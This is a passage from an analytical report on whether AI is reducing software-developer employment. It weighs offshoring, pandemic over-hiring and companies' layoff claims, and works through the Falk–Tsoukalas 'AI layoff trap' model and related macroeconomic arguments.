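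A company that has learned to manage remote developers may start hiring developers in a cheaper country. US data would then show fewer coders in industries that were otherwise growing. Using their method, Crane and Soto would attribute that pattern to a shock specific to coders. Neither they nor Brynjolfsson and colleagues can observe jobs abroad.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations that people can do remotely with those they can't. In both groups, employment of young workers grew more slowly in the occupations more exposed to AI. Offshoring can hardly explain this pattern among bank tellers and receptionists, but it could still explain it among programmers, whose work is easy to do remotely. Lambert and Schindler found that AI exposure no longer clearly predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires once they took remote work into account. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues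 ran the same analysis on ADP data, the link to AI remained and the link to remote work shrank. The disagreement seems to come from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job adverts.

Raymond and Dillon's study is still the most direct evidence, and it found no sign of a shift to India. But it concerns only whether AI caused offshoring. Companies may have moved jobs abroad for other reasons, and these sources can't rule that out.

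### Pandemic over-hiring

Over-hiring is the most serious rival explanation for software. Official payroll statistics, as Crane and Soto compile them, show how abruptly growth stopped in the industries that employ the most coders. The figures cover all staff in each industry and give average growth per year:

| Industry | Before the pandemic | February 2020 to October 2022 | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
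| Software publishing | 8.8% | 10.4% | 0.1% |
| Computer systems design | 3.3% | 3.9% | −1.3% |
| All industries with many coders | 3.8% | 4.7% | −1.0% |
| All private employers | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% |

Crane and Soto compared the industries that employ many coders with others that had grown at different speeds before the pandemic. Employment in the industries with many coders was about what would be expected from their earlier growth. A correction after a boom is therefore enough to explain the slump in these industries as a whole, without any effect from AI. It does not explain why employment of coders fell relative to that of other workers in the same industries, unless companies had over-hired coders in particular.

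The boom also makes November 2022 a misleading baseline for developers. By then, young workers in exposed occupations as a whole had returned to their usual relative position, but hiring of software engineers peaked in 2022, so any comparison with the end of that year will make a later fall look worse.

The difference between age groups also doesn't prove that AI is responsible. A long hiring freeze, whatever its cause, would shrink the youngest group first, because almost everyone aged 22 to 25 in November 2022 had left that age group by June 2026. The same problem affects the junior posts in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the same gap appears in occupations that need no degree, where people start work earlier and a freeze should affect exposed and unexposed jobs more equally. This supports their general claim but is weaker evidence about software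 jobs, most of which go to graduates.

A post-pandemic correction alone does not easily explain the hiring data. A company that hired too many people in 2021 should have worked off the excess through ordinary turnover within a few years, yet US hiring of software engineers was still falling in early 2026. A general hiring freeze also would not produce the contrast that Raymond and Dillon found between coding-heavy and other junior roles. However, they estimate that wider shocks account for at least half of the fall in technical hiring between 2022 and 2024. AI is a more plausible cause of the decline in young developers' employment after 2024, when the tools were better and the correction should have been fading.

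## What employers say about AI and job cuts

Payroll records show that employers hired fewer young developers after 2022, but they don't show why. Many employers have named AI when announcing layoffs, but their explanations are weak evidence because they can gain from exaggerating or hiding AI's role, and they may misjudge it themselves.

A company looks better managed if it credits AI for job cuts than if it admits to over-hiring. Narayanan and Kapoor use the common term "AI washing" for exaggerating AI's role in this way. They cite a survey in which 59 percent of US hiring managers said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it is received better than financial trouble. But managers can emphasise a reason without inventing it, so the survey doesn't show that 59 percent of these explanations are false.

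It is less clear that investors react to layoff announcements as well as executives may hope. *Goldman Sachs expects layoffs to keep rising* (Clifford, 2025) reports that the bank found share prices fell by an average of 2 percent after such announcements, even when companies attributed the cuts to automation.

Other companies have reason not to mention AI when they cut jobs. Saying that AI replaced staff can anger customers, unions and remaining employees, so it is safer to call the cuts "restructuring".

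Executives can also be sincerely wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box and says chief executives can build a quick prototype with AI but don't see the 90 percent of the work needed to turn it into a finished product.

### Counting layoffs attributed to AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies announced and attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The count averages about 5,000 a month and leaves out hiring freezes and unfilled posts. Goldman's model, which tries to include these as well as any jobs AI adds, put the net loss in affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June.

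Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes a similar monthly count for US employers. The count had reached 214,218 by the end of November, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). Employers announced 142,393 of those cuts in 2026, or 21 percent of all the cuts they announced this year. Challenger relies on the reason the employer gives without verifying it, and some announced cuts never happen.

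The monthly figures swing too much to reflect changes in what AI can do. Employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. A few large announcements can dominate a month. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and named AI among the reasons. Employers in Ohio, where the company is based, announced 15,790 cuts that month, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. Most of November's AI total may therefore come from one manufacturer's plan for the next four years.

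Counts of job cuts at technology companies vary with the method used to assign a cause. Blumenfeld puts the industry's announced cuts, for all reasons and all kinds of staff, at 178,450 in the first eleven months of 2026, up 16 percent on a year earlier. Sandle (2026), in *AI revolution comes at a human cost*, gives a total of more than 226,000 and cites research connecting almost half of them to AI "adoption and investment". That would be around 110,000 jobs in one industry, nearly as many as Challenger attributed to AI across all US industries up to October.

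The word "investment" may account for much of the difference, because it can cover companies that cut staff to pay for AI. Lichtenberg reports that Andy Challenger, an executive at the outplacement firm, said in April that even where AI does not replace a job, the money that paid for it may go to AI. A programmer can therefore lose a job because of AI even though no AI system has taken over the work.

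Some trackers attribute job cuts to AI even more loosely. Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* lists 32,000 job cuts at the delivery company UPS and 23,000 at Microsoft as tied to AI. Together, these two entries equal about a quarter of Goldman's count, and they appear to include all of each company's job cuts, whatever the cause.

### Block

Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, announced on 26 February 2026 that it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 employees. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, wrote to shareholders that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company" (Kurtenbach, 2026). The finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, said developer velocity had risen by more than 40 percent since September as engineers adopted AI tools, according to PYMNTS's *Block Slashes Staff as Primary Banking Actives Jump 22% to 9.3M*.

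That gain would not explain the size of the cut even if velocity measured useful output perfectly. If each member of a team produces 1.4 times as much, the team can do its old work with 71 percent of its people (1/1.4), a reduction of 29 percent. Block cut about 40 percent of the whole company, including people whose work the velocity figure doesn't cover, such as recruiters. Fortune (2026) reported that one of the employees dismissed had joined weeks earlier to build AI.

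Block had other reasons to cut jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor say that its headcount had more than tripled during the pandemic and that it was under massive financial pressure. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) describes a restructuring that began in 2024, with repeated job cuts, while the share price lagged. But "massive" looks too strong, because SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that gross profit rose 24 percent to $2.87 billion in the last quarter of 2025. The pressure seems to have come more from shareholders and an oversized staff than from weak sales.

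Block's shares jumped more than 20 percent in early trading after it announced the layoffs. The company published better-than-expected results at the same time, so the jump doesn't show how much investors liked the layoffs or the explanation for them.

Naoko Takeda, a data scientist on the Cash App team, disputed that explanation, writing that Block had "shoved AI down everyone's throats" with "very limited gains in productivity". This is one person's account, but Takeda quit despite the offer of a 75 percent raise, while Dorsey and Ahuja were defending a decision they had just made.

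Within weeks Block had rehired about four people, in engineering, recruiting and other departments, according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a few laid-off employees* (2026). One of them said managers had blamed the layoff on a clerical error. Four out of 4,000 is too few to suggest that the company regretted the cuts. In August Dorsey said that Block was developing and releasing products faster than before and that other businesses could copy its approach, according to Adams's *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (2026).

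According to Block's accounts, gross profit in the third quarter of 2026 was 22 percent higher than a year earlier, so it was growing almost as fast as before the layoffs. Adjusted operating income rose 92 percent, which 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes almost entirely to Cash App's lending. Block kept growing with about 40 percent fewer people. AI may have taken over much of the laid-off employees' work, or Block, which had tripled its staff, may never have needed so many people.

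Dorsey has since explained the cuts more in terms of management. According to Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026), he said the company's chain of command slowed information down and he wanted fewer bosses.

### Snap and Intuit

Snap, which owns the messaging app Snapchat, laid off about 1,000 people in April. In a memo, its chief executive, Evan Spiegel, gave AI as the main reason and said that it generated 65 percent of the company's new code. Narayanan and Kapoor point instead to financial pressure. Snap had made a loss in every full year since it went public in 2017, its shares had fallen by more than 30 percent in 2026, and an activist investor was campaigning for lower costs.

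They also argue that if AI had driven the layoffs, programming jobs would have disappeared across the company, but 150 of the cuts were spread over many different roles in the division that develops augmented reality (digital images laid over a view of the real world). This suggests that Snap was scaling back a product. But the division accounts for only about 15 percent of the layoffs, so its cuts are weak evidence about the other 850 or so. Financial pressure doesn't rule out AI as a cause either, since a company that has to save money will look for work it can now do with fewer people.

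Intuit, which makes tax and accounting software, announced about 3,000 job cuts in May, alongside deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. Press reports connected the cuts to the deals, but the chief executive said that "none of it had to do with AI". Intuit was removing "coordination-heavy roles" and surplus layers of management.

This is close to Dorsey's later account of Block. Both companies wanted fewer people passing information between teams, but Block credited AI and Intuit denied that it played any part. A count of job cuts that employers attribute to AI would include Block's 4,000 and leave out Intuit's 3,000, although the two cases may differ mostly in what the chief executives chose to say. Intuit's denial needs as much checking as Block's claim, because a company that has just bought AI services has a reason not to alarm the employees who will use them.

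### Where AI's role is better documented

AI's role in job cuts is clearest at companies such as Chegg and Stack Overflow, whose users left for chatbots. Outsiders can check that kind of loss in sales or website traffic.

Narayanan and Kapoor also find it credible that AI causes layoffs at companies that sell it, such as IBM and SAP. These companies move jobs from older products to AI products because customers are buying more AI products. Employees with the wrong skills can lose their jobs, as they would after any change in what customers want.

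Direct replacement is harder to establish. Founder Reports lists 700 jobs lost at the payments company Klarna between 2022 and 2024, followed by a reversal in 2025. To show that AI agents had lastingly replaced engineers, a company would have to identify which tasks the agents took over from the people who left and show that the software remained as reliable. It would also have to show that it had not been overstaffed or passed the work to contractors.

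Narayanan and Kapoor write that every AI-driven software layoff they examined had another explanation, but they don't say how many they examined. Companies rarely publish records detailed enough to show why they cut jobs, so a layoff that AI did cause could easily go unnoticed. Layoffs are also a poor place to look for AI's effect on jobs, because firms adopting AI tools have adjusted mainly by hiring less.

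### New York's tick-box

The WARN Act requires US employers to give notice of large layoffs. In March 2025 New York became the first state to add a box to its notice form to identify layoffs caused by "technological innovation or automation". An employer that ticks the box then chooses the technology, such as AI or robotics, from a menu.

More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked the box. The state's labour department told Narayanan and Kapoor that one company had done so by late May 2026. That company was Nespresso, and its notice covered 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers laid off in the period, or about 0.2 percent.

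Employers blame AI for job cuts far more often in public announcements than in New York's layoff notices. In Challenger's national figures, employers attributed about 5 percent of the cuts they announced in the first eleven months of 2025 to AI, and 21 percent in the same months of 2026. At those rates, they would have attributed between about 1,200 and 5,100 of the layoffs in New York's notices to AI. The state's mix of industries could explain part of the gap but hardly all of it, so companies are either overstating AI's role in public or leaving it off the form.

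Employers have reasons not to tick the box for AI. Citing AI in a press release can attract investors, but ticking the box brings no benefit and could lead to bad publicity or awkward questions from officials. The wording is also ambiguous, so a company might reasonably leave the box blank if it expected AI to take over the work later, if it was cutting staff to fund AI, or if AI was one cause among several. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such under-reporting is possible, though they have no specific evidence of it.

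The notices also cover only layoffs. Federal and state politicians are considering wider reporting requirements, which would have to include hiring to give a full picture. For now, the form is decent evidence that companies seldom admit to AI layoffs when they have nothing to gain from it, but much weaker evidence that such layoffs are rare.

### Cuts made in anticipation

In a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives around the world, only 2 percent said they had made large staff cuts because of AI they had actually put to use. Sixty percent had cut staff in anticipation of AI, with 21 percent making large cuts and 39 percent making small or moderate ones.

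J. P. Gownder, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, also says that when Forrester asks companies planning AI layoffs whether they have a tested system ready to do the work, nine times out of ten they do not and have not started on one. This figure comes from conversations with companies, not a random sample.

Narayanan and Kapoor treat these answers as more evidence of AI washing, and take the tenfold gap between 21 and 2 percent to mean that executives have believed misleading stories about AI. But an executive who cuts staff because they sincerely expect AI to do the work is not using AI as an excuse. That belief caused the job loss, even if it turns out to be wrong. The cuts may also prove correct, because a company that expects to need fewer engineers next year has reason to start shrinking now. The survey does undermine any claim that companies which cut staff "because of AI" have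 already automated the jobs.

The percentages are shares of executives, not of jobs, and the survey covered business in general, so they don't measure how many software engineers were affected. Other surveys give very different numbers. In October 2025, Goldman's investment bankers reported that 11 percent of their clients were actively cutting jobs because of AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Goldman Sachs survey says only 11% of companies are actively linking layoffs*). These reports are secondhand, and clients may not have told the bankers about every job cut.

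### Using employers' statements alongside hiring data

The surveys make it more plausible that employers cut junior hiring in 2023 because they expected AI to take over the work, as Hosseini and Lichtinger suggested. They also point to a test of that explanation. If the expectations were too high, companies that cut staff in anticipation of AI should start hiring again once their AI projects disappoint, while companies that had already automated the work should not.

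A layoff announcement is more informative when it names the work AI has taken over, because outsiders can then check the claim. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data firm Lightcast, said in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) that workplace AI projects fail when companies start by asking what they can automate instead of which business problem they want to solve. A layoff memo that gives only the share of code written by AI has the same weakness, since it doesn't identify any job the company no longer needs.

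Announcements of job cuts can't show how much displacement there has been. By Rachitsky's figures, US companies hired about 126,000 fewer software engineers in the year to April 2026 than at the peak in 2022. This fall in hiring has several causes, and almost none of it would appear in a count of layoffs. But it is nearly as large as the number of job cuts that US employers attributed to AI across all occupations in the first eleven months of 2026.

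## Would mass replacement destroy firms' own customers?

Employees are also customers. If enough companies replace their staff with AI, the people who lose their jobs will buy less, and the companies could lose more in sales than they save on wages. A company that keeps its own staff may still lose customers, because it can't prevent its rivals from dismissing theirs. Noticing the danger may therefore not be enough to make companies stop, though some people expect it to be.

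*The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026), by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, models this problem mathematically. The model centres on a demand externality, which means that one firm's job cuts reduce other firms' sales, and the firm making the cuts does not pay for that loss. The idea is older than AI. Ganz (2026), in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I*, compares it to Karl Marx's view that competition forces each firm to do things that damage the system all firms depend on.

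### How the trap works

The model describes an industry of identical firms, each of which decides what share of its tasks to automate. It uses these quantities:

- w is a worker's pay for one task and c is the cost of having AI do it, so automating the task saves s = w − c.
- L is the share of their income that workers spend on the industry's products, and h is the share of lost pay that displaced workers get back through new jobs or benefits. Each automated task therefore costs the industry ℓ = L(1 − h)w in sales.
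- k is friction, meaning how steeply the cost of fitting AI into the firm's work rises as the firm automates more.
- N is the number of firms, which share the industry's sales equally.

Suppose one firm automates a share a of its tasks, and the average across all firms is ā. Compared with no automation anywhere, the firm's profit per task changes by:

s·a − ℓ·ā − (k/2)·a²

The three terms are the saving on wages, the lost sales and the cost of fitting AI in. When a single firm automates one more task, it keeps the whole saving s but bears only 1/N of the lost sales. It stops when the next task would save no more than it costs, which happens at:

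a = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If all the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss of sales and choose:

a = (s − ℓ)/k

The gap between the two is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, which grows with the number of firms, N. The gap is zero for a monopolist because it bears all the lost sales itself.

Understanding the trap does not help a firm escape it. Its rivals' choices affect how much it sells, but they don't appear in the formula for the best share of tasks to automate, so that share is the same whether they hold back or not.

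For an example, take seven firms that pay workers 1 per task and could have AI do each task for 0.3. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products, displaced workers get back 30 percent of their lost pay, and k is 1. Then s is 0.7 and ℓ is 0.35. Each firm automates 65 percent of its tasks, although 35 percent would give the firms the highest joint profit. All the amounts in the table are per task:

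| Share of tasks automated | Saving on wages | Cost of fitting AI in | Lost sales | Change in profit | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 35% | 0.245 | 0.061 | 0.123 | +0.061 | 0.755 |
| 65% | 0.455 | 0.211 | 0.228 | +0.016 | 0.545 |

By automating too much, the firms give up about three-quarters of the profit that AI could have added. Workers lose far more, as their income, including the income displaced workers recover, falls by almost half.

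### When firms end up worse off than without AI

In this example the firms still earn slightly more than they would have without any automation, but they would have earned even more by automating less. Replacement is therefore self-defeating only in a weak sense. People who say that mass replacement would defeat itself usually make the stronger claim that firms would end up poorer than if they had never automated.

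The stronger result, that firms end up worse off than without AI, requires them to automate more than twice the share that maximises their joint profit. Joint profit rises up to that share and then falls at the same rate, so at double the share it is back to its level without AI. In the example, double the share is 70 percent, just above the 65 percent the firms choose. In general, as long as some tasks remain with people, the stronger result holds when s is more than ℓ/N but less than ℓ(2 − 1/N).

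With these numbers, the upper limit is 0.65. If AI cost 0.4 per task instead of 0.3, the saving would be 0.6 and each firm would lose 0.014 per task compared with no automation. The strong form of the trap therefore occurs only when AI is cheap enough that each firm wants to automate, but too expensive for the savings to make up for the lost sales. If AI keeps getting cheaper while pay and spending habits stay the same, firms move out of the strong form of the trap.

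Falk and Tsoukalas also study the case with no friction, where each firm automates everything or nothing. If s is between ℓ/N and ℓ, every firm automates everything and loses ℓ − s per task. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off.

But the example's other numbers don't produce that outcome. With s at 0.7 and ℓ at 0.35, firms facing no friction would gain 0.35 per task by replacing everyone, so they would have no reason to hold back even if they could all agree to. Once k falls to 0.35, the gap disappears because full automation is best for each firm and for all of them together. If AI costs 30 percent of a wage, full replacement would leave firms worse off only if each displaced worker cut spending on the industry's products by more than 70 percent of the lost wage.

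Firms' self-interest is therefore a poor safeguard for workers. Competition keeps firms from avoiding the trap where it exists, and where AI is cheap and easy to install, mass replacement can be profitable for firms as a group even while workers lose most of their income.

### Six policies tested on the model

Falk and Tsoukalas ask which policies would close the gap between what firms do and what would maximise their joint profit. The table applies their formulas to the example, where the gap starts at 30 percentage points.

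| Policy | Gap in the example | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining that doubles h to 60% | 17 points | Narrows it |
| Universal basic income | 30 points | No effect |
| Tax on capital income | 30 points | No effect |
| Giving workers all of the profits | 26 points | Narrows it |
| Agreement among four of the seven firms | 15 points for those four | Narrows it, but would not hold |
| Tax of 0.30 per automated task | 0 | Closes it |

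A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount whether or not they have a job. It raises spending, and with it firms' sales, but a worker who loses a job still loses as much income as before, so a firm has the same incentive to automate the next task. A tax on capital income doesn't change that incentive either. If the government takes 30 percent of all profits, the choice that gives the highest profit before tax still gives the highest profit after it.

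Sharing profits with workers does change the calculation, because workers spend part of the money on what the industry sells. But in the example, only half of what workers receive comes back to the industry as sales, and most of those sales go to rivals. A firm that gave its workers an extra dollar would get back about 7 cents, so no firm would do this voluntarily.

Negotiation also fails to solve the problem. When a firm replaces workers, its rivals lose sales, and a deal between the firm and its own workers can't cover those losses, although severance pay would help by raising h. An agreement among the firms would cover them, but each firm would gain by secretly automating more than agreed, and the others could not easily check.

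A tax per automated task works because it reduces the saving from automating the next task, which determines whether a firm automates it. Each firm already bears one-seventh of the loss its automation causes (ℓ/N, or 0.05). A tax of 0.30 charges it for the rest, so it stops automating at 35 percent. Even a tax half that size would recover three-quarters of the firms' lost profit, because lost profit grows with the square of the gap between actual automation and the 35 percent level. Someone would still have to decide what counts as an automated task when an engineer and an agent share the work.

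The tax makes both sides better off only if the government returns the money to the firms. If it keeps the revenue, each firm earns 0.044 less per task than it would without any AI, which is worse than the race the tax was meant to stop. If it gives the money to displaced workers, their spending returns some of it to firms, but firms still gain less than 0.01 per task, compared with 0.016 in the race. Workers' income would be about 0.85 instead of 0.545. That may be good for society, but firms would have reason to oppose it.

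One version of the paper's abstract says that only such a tax can eliminate the problem, while the version Ganz quoted in August says just that it can. The weaker claim is more accurate, because retraining or wage insurance that restored all of the lost income would also close the gap by making ℓ zero. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little. Falk and Tsoukalas's case for a tax therefore depends on their judgement that displaced workers won't recover their full income.

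The finding about basic income has drawn the most criticism. Scott, who founded an organisation that campaigns for basic income, calls the paper's core idea "genuinely good" in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* but rejects this finding. Falk and Tsoukalas say they modelled only one kind of payment. They also see a role for basic income alongside the tax, because it would protect living standards even though it wouldn't slow automation.

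### Where the saved money goes

In the basic model, AI produces as much per task as a worker does, so the industry's output never changes. Total spending falls, so prices fall until customers buy everything. For example, suppose that for every task, outside buyers spend 1.5 on the industry's products and the industry's workers spend 0.5. When firms automate 65 percent of tasks, workers' spending drops to about 0.27 and total spending drops from 2 to 1.77. Prices fall by 11 percent. Outside buyers spend the same amount and get about 13 percent more, while workers get almost 40 percent less.

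In this model nothing goes unsold, so it doesn't describe a recession. The revenue that firms lose is money that buyers save. Falk and Tsoukalas leave out this saving when they call the result a deadweight loss, a loss that benefits nobody. Firms that agreed to limit automation to keep their revenue up would look much like a cartel, and economists don't usually judge competition by whether it reduces profits.

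A better argument for the paper's conclusion starts from idle workers. If output is fixed, society gains from automation only what the displaced workers go on to produce elsewhere. In the example, they recover 0.3 of each lost wage. Even if all of that comes from new work, it only offsets the 0.3 that the AI costs to run, so society gains nothing, although the firm saves 0.7. If displaced workers quickly found jobs at 80 percent of their old pay, society would gain 0.5 per task before the cost of integrating the AI. (This treats pay as a fair measure of what people produce and puts no value on their free time.) On this argument, how much automation is too much depends mainly on how quickly displaced workers find new jobs and how well those jobs pay.

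Falk and Tsoukalas cite evidence that workers displaced in the past suffered large, lasting losses of earnings. They also accept that earlier technologies often led to better-paid work eventually. Their model has only one period, so it can't represent a worker who earns nothing for a year and recovers fully in the third year.

The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. In an extension where they spend half, the gap narrows only from 30 to 26 points. The model also leaves out spending by the chip makers, power companies and AI developers that receive c, the money firms pay for AI. If they spent half of it on the industry's products, as workers do, the demand loss per task would fall from 0.35 to 0.20 and the gap to 17 points.

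The other extensions address objections economists would probably raise first. Firms might enter or leave the industry until it reached an efficient size, but each firm would still bear only a fraction of the lost sales. Pay might fall as displaced workers compete for the remaining jobs, which would make automation less attractive. If pay in the example fell by a fifth, the gap would shrink to 24 points, but workers who kept their jobs would be poorer too.

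AI might also produce more per task than a person. Falk and Tsoukalas find that this widens the gap, because each firm then automates partly to take customers from its rivals, and those gains cancel out when every firm does the same. They add that buyers get more for their money, so better AI need not make society worse off overall.

That extension assumes that total spending on the industry depends on people's incomes and not on its prices, so customers spend the same amount however cheap the products become. This means the price elasticity of demand is exactly 1. If demand for software is more elastic, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, total spending would grow as prices fell and could replace the lost sales. If it is less elastic, revenue would shrink faster than the model predicts.

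### How lost spending could cause a slump

Showing how automation could reduce the economy's total output requires a different model. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) provides one, in which wages adjust slowly and spending depends on who receives the income. In the model, workers spend everything they earn, while capital owners save a larger share of their income as they get richer. When AI takes over tasks, income moves from workers to owners, and total spending falls unless something else makes up the difference.

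In their model, the share of income that goes to capital, J, equals the share of tasks that machines perform. If the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged, J multiplied by total output stays constant in the long run. Output therefore changes by this factor:

old J / new J

In the paper's numerical example, AI raises J, the share of income that doesn't go to workers, from 40 to 43 percent. The economy could produce 10 percent more, but actual output falls by 7 percent (0.40/0.43 = 0.93). Workers receive 57 percent of a smaller total instead of 60 percent of the original, so their income falls by about 12 percent. The new technology encourages companies to invest more, but the prospect of weak sales discourages them, and in this example the two effects cancel out.

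Each firm automates to cut costs and sell more, but together they can end up selling less, which Fornaro and Wolf call a "paradox of productivity". Owners' share of income rises just enough to make up for the fall in output, so owners as a group lose nothing and workers bear the whole loss. In the layoff-trap model, by contrast, owners also do worse than they could have.

A central bank can lower interest rates to encourage spending, so the slump isn't inevitable. If the bank keeps everyone employed, output gradually rises by 10 percent. Workers' income first falls, because they lose part of their share before companies have built the equipment that raises production. In the end they get 57 percent of an economy that is 10 percent larger, so their income is about 4.5 percent higher than at the start.

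Two things could stop the central bank from achieving this. Early in the transition, keeping everyone in work requires real wages to fall. Employers rarely cut pay in money terms, so prices have to rise instead, and the bank must choose between higher inflation and higher unemployment. Later, once the boom in AI investment is over, weak spending by workers may require interest rates below zero. Central banks can't cut rates much below zero, so the economy could stay below its potential.

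For this reason the researchers propose employment subsidies or cuts in labour taxes. These reduce inflation by lowering the cost of employing people, and they give workers more to spend. Like Falk and Tsoukalas's tax, they make workers cheaper relative to machines, but the subsidy in this model is mainly meant to support spending and is too small to change which tasks firms automate.

Fornaro and Wolf do not claim that a slump is the most likely outcome, and they describe their choice of numbers as highly speculative. They also leave out other effects of AI, such as faster scientific progress, which could raise investment and spending. To isolate the problem, their slump scenario assumes that the central bank does not act, though a real central bank would if it faced a 7 percent fall in output.

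### Prices as a brake

In February 2026, the investment research company Citrini Research published a much more dramatic account, *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*. It is an imagined history in which AI takes over office work and unemployment reaches 10 percent. Laid-off workers spend less, and companies respond by buying more AI and cutting more jobs, a loop that Citrini described as having "no natural brake". Failing loans and mortgages spread the damage.

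In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht replied to Citrini that falling prices would slow the downward spiral it predicted. When AI makes a service cheaper to provide, its price falls, and customers buy more of it or spend the saving on something else. A software supplier may lose revenue when its customers cut staff, but those customers' costs have also fallen. Albrecht accepts that downward spirals sometimes happen, as in financial panics, but says Citrini doesn't explain why the usual corrections would fail, which anyone predicting a spiral must do.

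He also objects to Citrini's idea of "ghost GDP", output that appears in national accounts but never reaches the real economy. Every dollar of output is income for someone. In Citrini's scenario labour's share of income falls from 56 to 46 percent, and the other ten points go to owners, who spend the money or save it. Savings finance investment, such as the hundreds of billions of dollars technology companies are putting into data centres.

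This is a good reply to Citrini but not to Fornaro and Wolf, who supply the explanation Albrecht asks for. Wages adjust slowly, owners save more than workers, and a central bank may be unwilling or unable to cut interest rates enough. The accounting rule holds during a slump too. If owners want to save more but companies don't want to invest more, total income falls until saving equals investment. Both sides can agree that the data-centre boom can prevent this while it lasts, but they differ on what happens after it ends.

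Albrecht's brake also works only if competition makes firms pass lower costs on to customers, and only as fast as prices and wages adjust. Meanwhile, households have mortgage payments due each month, which savings from cheaper software won't cover.

His second argument uses comparative advantage, the principle that people do best to specialise where their disadvantage is smallest. Suppose AI is 100 times as good as people at coding and 10 times as good at caring for patients. In an hour, AI could do 10 hours of human care work or 100 hours of human coding, so it makes sense to use AI for coding and leave care to people. There will be useful work for people even if AI is better at everything, at least as long as AI capacity is limited. But the principle doesn't determine what that work will pay, and Albrecht concedes that wages may fall. In the layoff-trap model, the principle implies that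 h is above zero, but not that h is close to 1.

*The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history,’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a broader case against fears of mass job loss, made by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. David George, a partner at the firm, says these fears assume a fixed amount of work, an error known as the lump-of-labour fallacy. He notes that after spreadsheets arrived, the US lost about one million bookkeepers and gained about 1.5 million financial analysts. The firm has billions of dollars invested in AI companies, so its argument should be checked, though that interest alone is not a reason to reject it.

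The spreadsheet example shows that new jobs can outnumber old ones, but not whether the bookkeepers got them or how long they waited. Both models of lost demand require only a period in which displaced people have less to spend, not a permanently fixed amount of work. Critics of the optimistic view stress speed for this reason. The economist Anton Korinek goes further and argues that if AI could do everything people can, labour would become "optional for the economy", in which case past recoveries would be no guide.

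### Do software engineers buy enough to matter?

The layoff-trap model fits software engineering badly if it is applied to the software industry alone. Businesses buy most software, and engineers spend very little of their income on their employers' products, so a software company that replaces its engineers loses almost none of its own customers. If L is 1 percent instead of 50 percent and the other numbers stay the same, firms automate 69.9 percent of tasks, which is negligibly more than the 69.3 percent that would maximise their joint profit.

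Falk and Tsoukalas would answer that layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others, so a single-industry model understates the harm. That is right, but the additional harm falls on businesses outside the software industry. Engineers who lose their jobs spend less on housing, cars and restaurants, and the businesses that sell those things have no influence over how many engineers a software company employs.

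A rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Coders hold 3.7 percent of US jobs. Suppose they earn twice the average wage and that labour receives 60 percent of national income, as in Fornaro and Wolf's example. Coders' pay is then about 4.4 percent of national income. If half of them lost their jobs and got back 30 percent of their pay elsewhere, about 1.6 percent of national income would move from labour to capital, roughly half the shift in Fornaro and Wolf's example. If the real interest rate did not change, their formula would give a fall in output of almost 4 percent.

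Such a fall would be a serious recession, but it would take an extreme loss of jobs and a central bank that did nothing. Crane and Soto found half a million coder jobs missing. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall and the people affected recovered only 30 percent of their pay, the same calculation gives a fall of about 0.7 percent, which a central bank could easily offset.

Albrecht points out that the US has about 160 million workers, and that many of them, in hospitals or on building sites for example, do jobs that AI will change much more slowly than programming. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI causes a net loss of 11,000 jobs a month, which adds up to less than 0.1 percent of all US workers in a year. According to Lichtenberg, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta found that more than 90 percent of firms saw no effect of AI on their employment over the previous three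 years. Job losses on this scale can't have reduced consumer spending by much.

Software companies face a more direct danger from other firms' layoffs, because many of them charge for each employee who uses the product. In Citrini's scenario, the software company ServiceNow loses revenue when its large customers cut office staff. If a bank with 10,000 licences dismisses a fifth of its staff, it cancels 2,000 licences, even if it depends on the software as much as before. A supplier can respond by charging for the work the software does instead of the number of people who use it. Until then, it loses sales whenever customers replace staff with AI, even if it sold them the AI.

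Falk and Tsoukalas suggest how to detect the trap in practice. Technology that cuts costs normally raises profits, so falling profits across an industry that is laying off large numbers of people would be hard to explain in any other way. They suggest looking at software services, customer support and the back offices of banks. A single company's profits can't show whether the trap exists, because in the model any one firm gains from cutting jobs while the others lose sales. Block's operating income, for example, rose after it cut 40 percent of its staff. Investigators would need profits for a whole industry, and would have to separate the effect of customers' lost income from that of ordinary price competition, which also lowers profits when every firm's costs fall.

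## Where senior engineers come from if juniors are not hired

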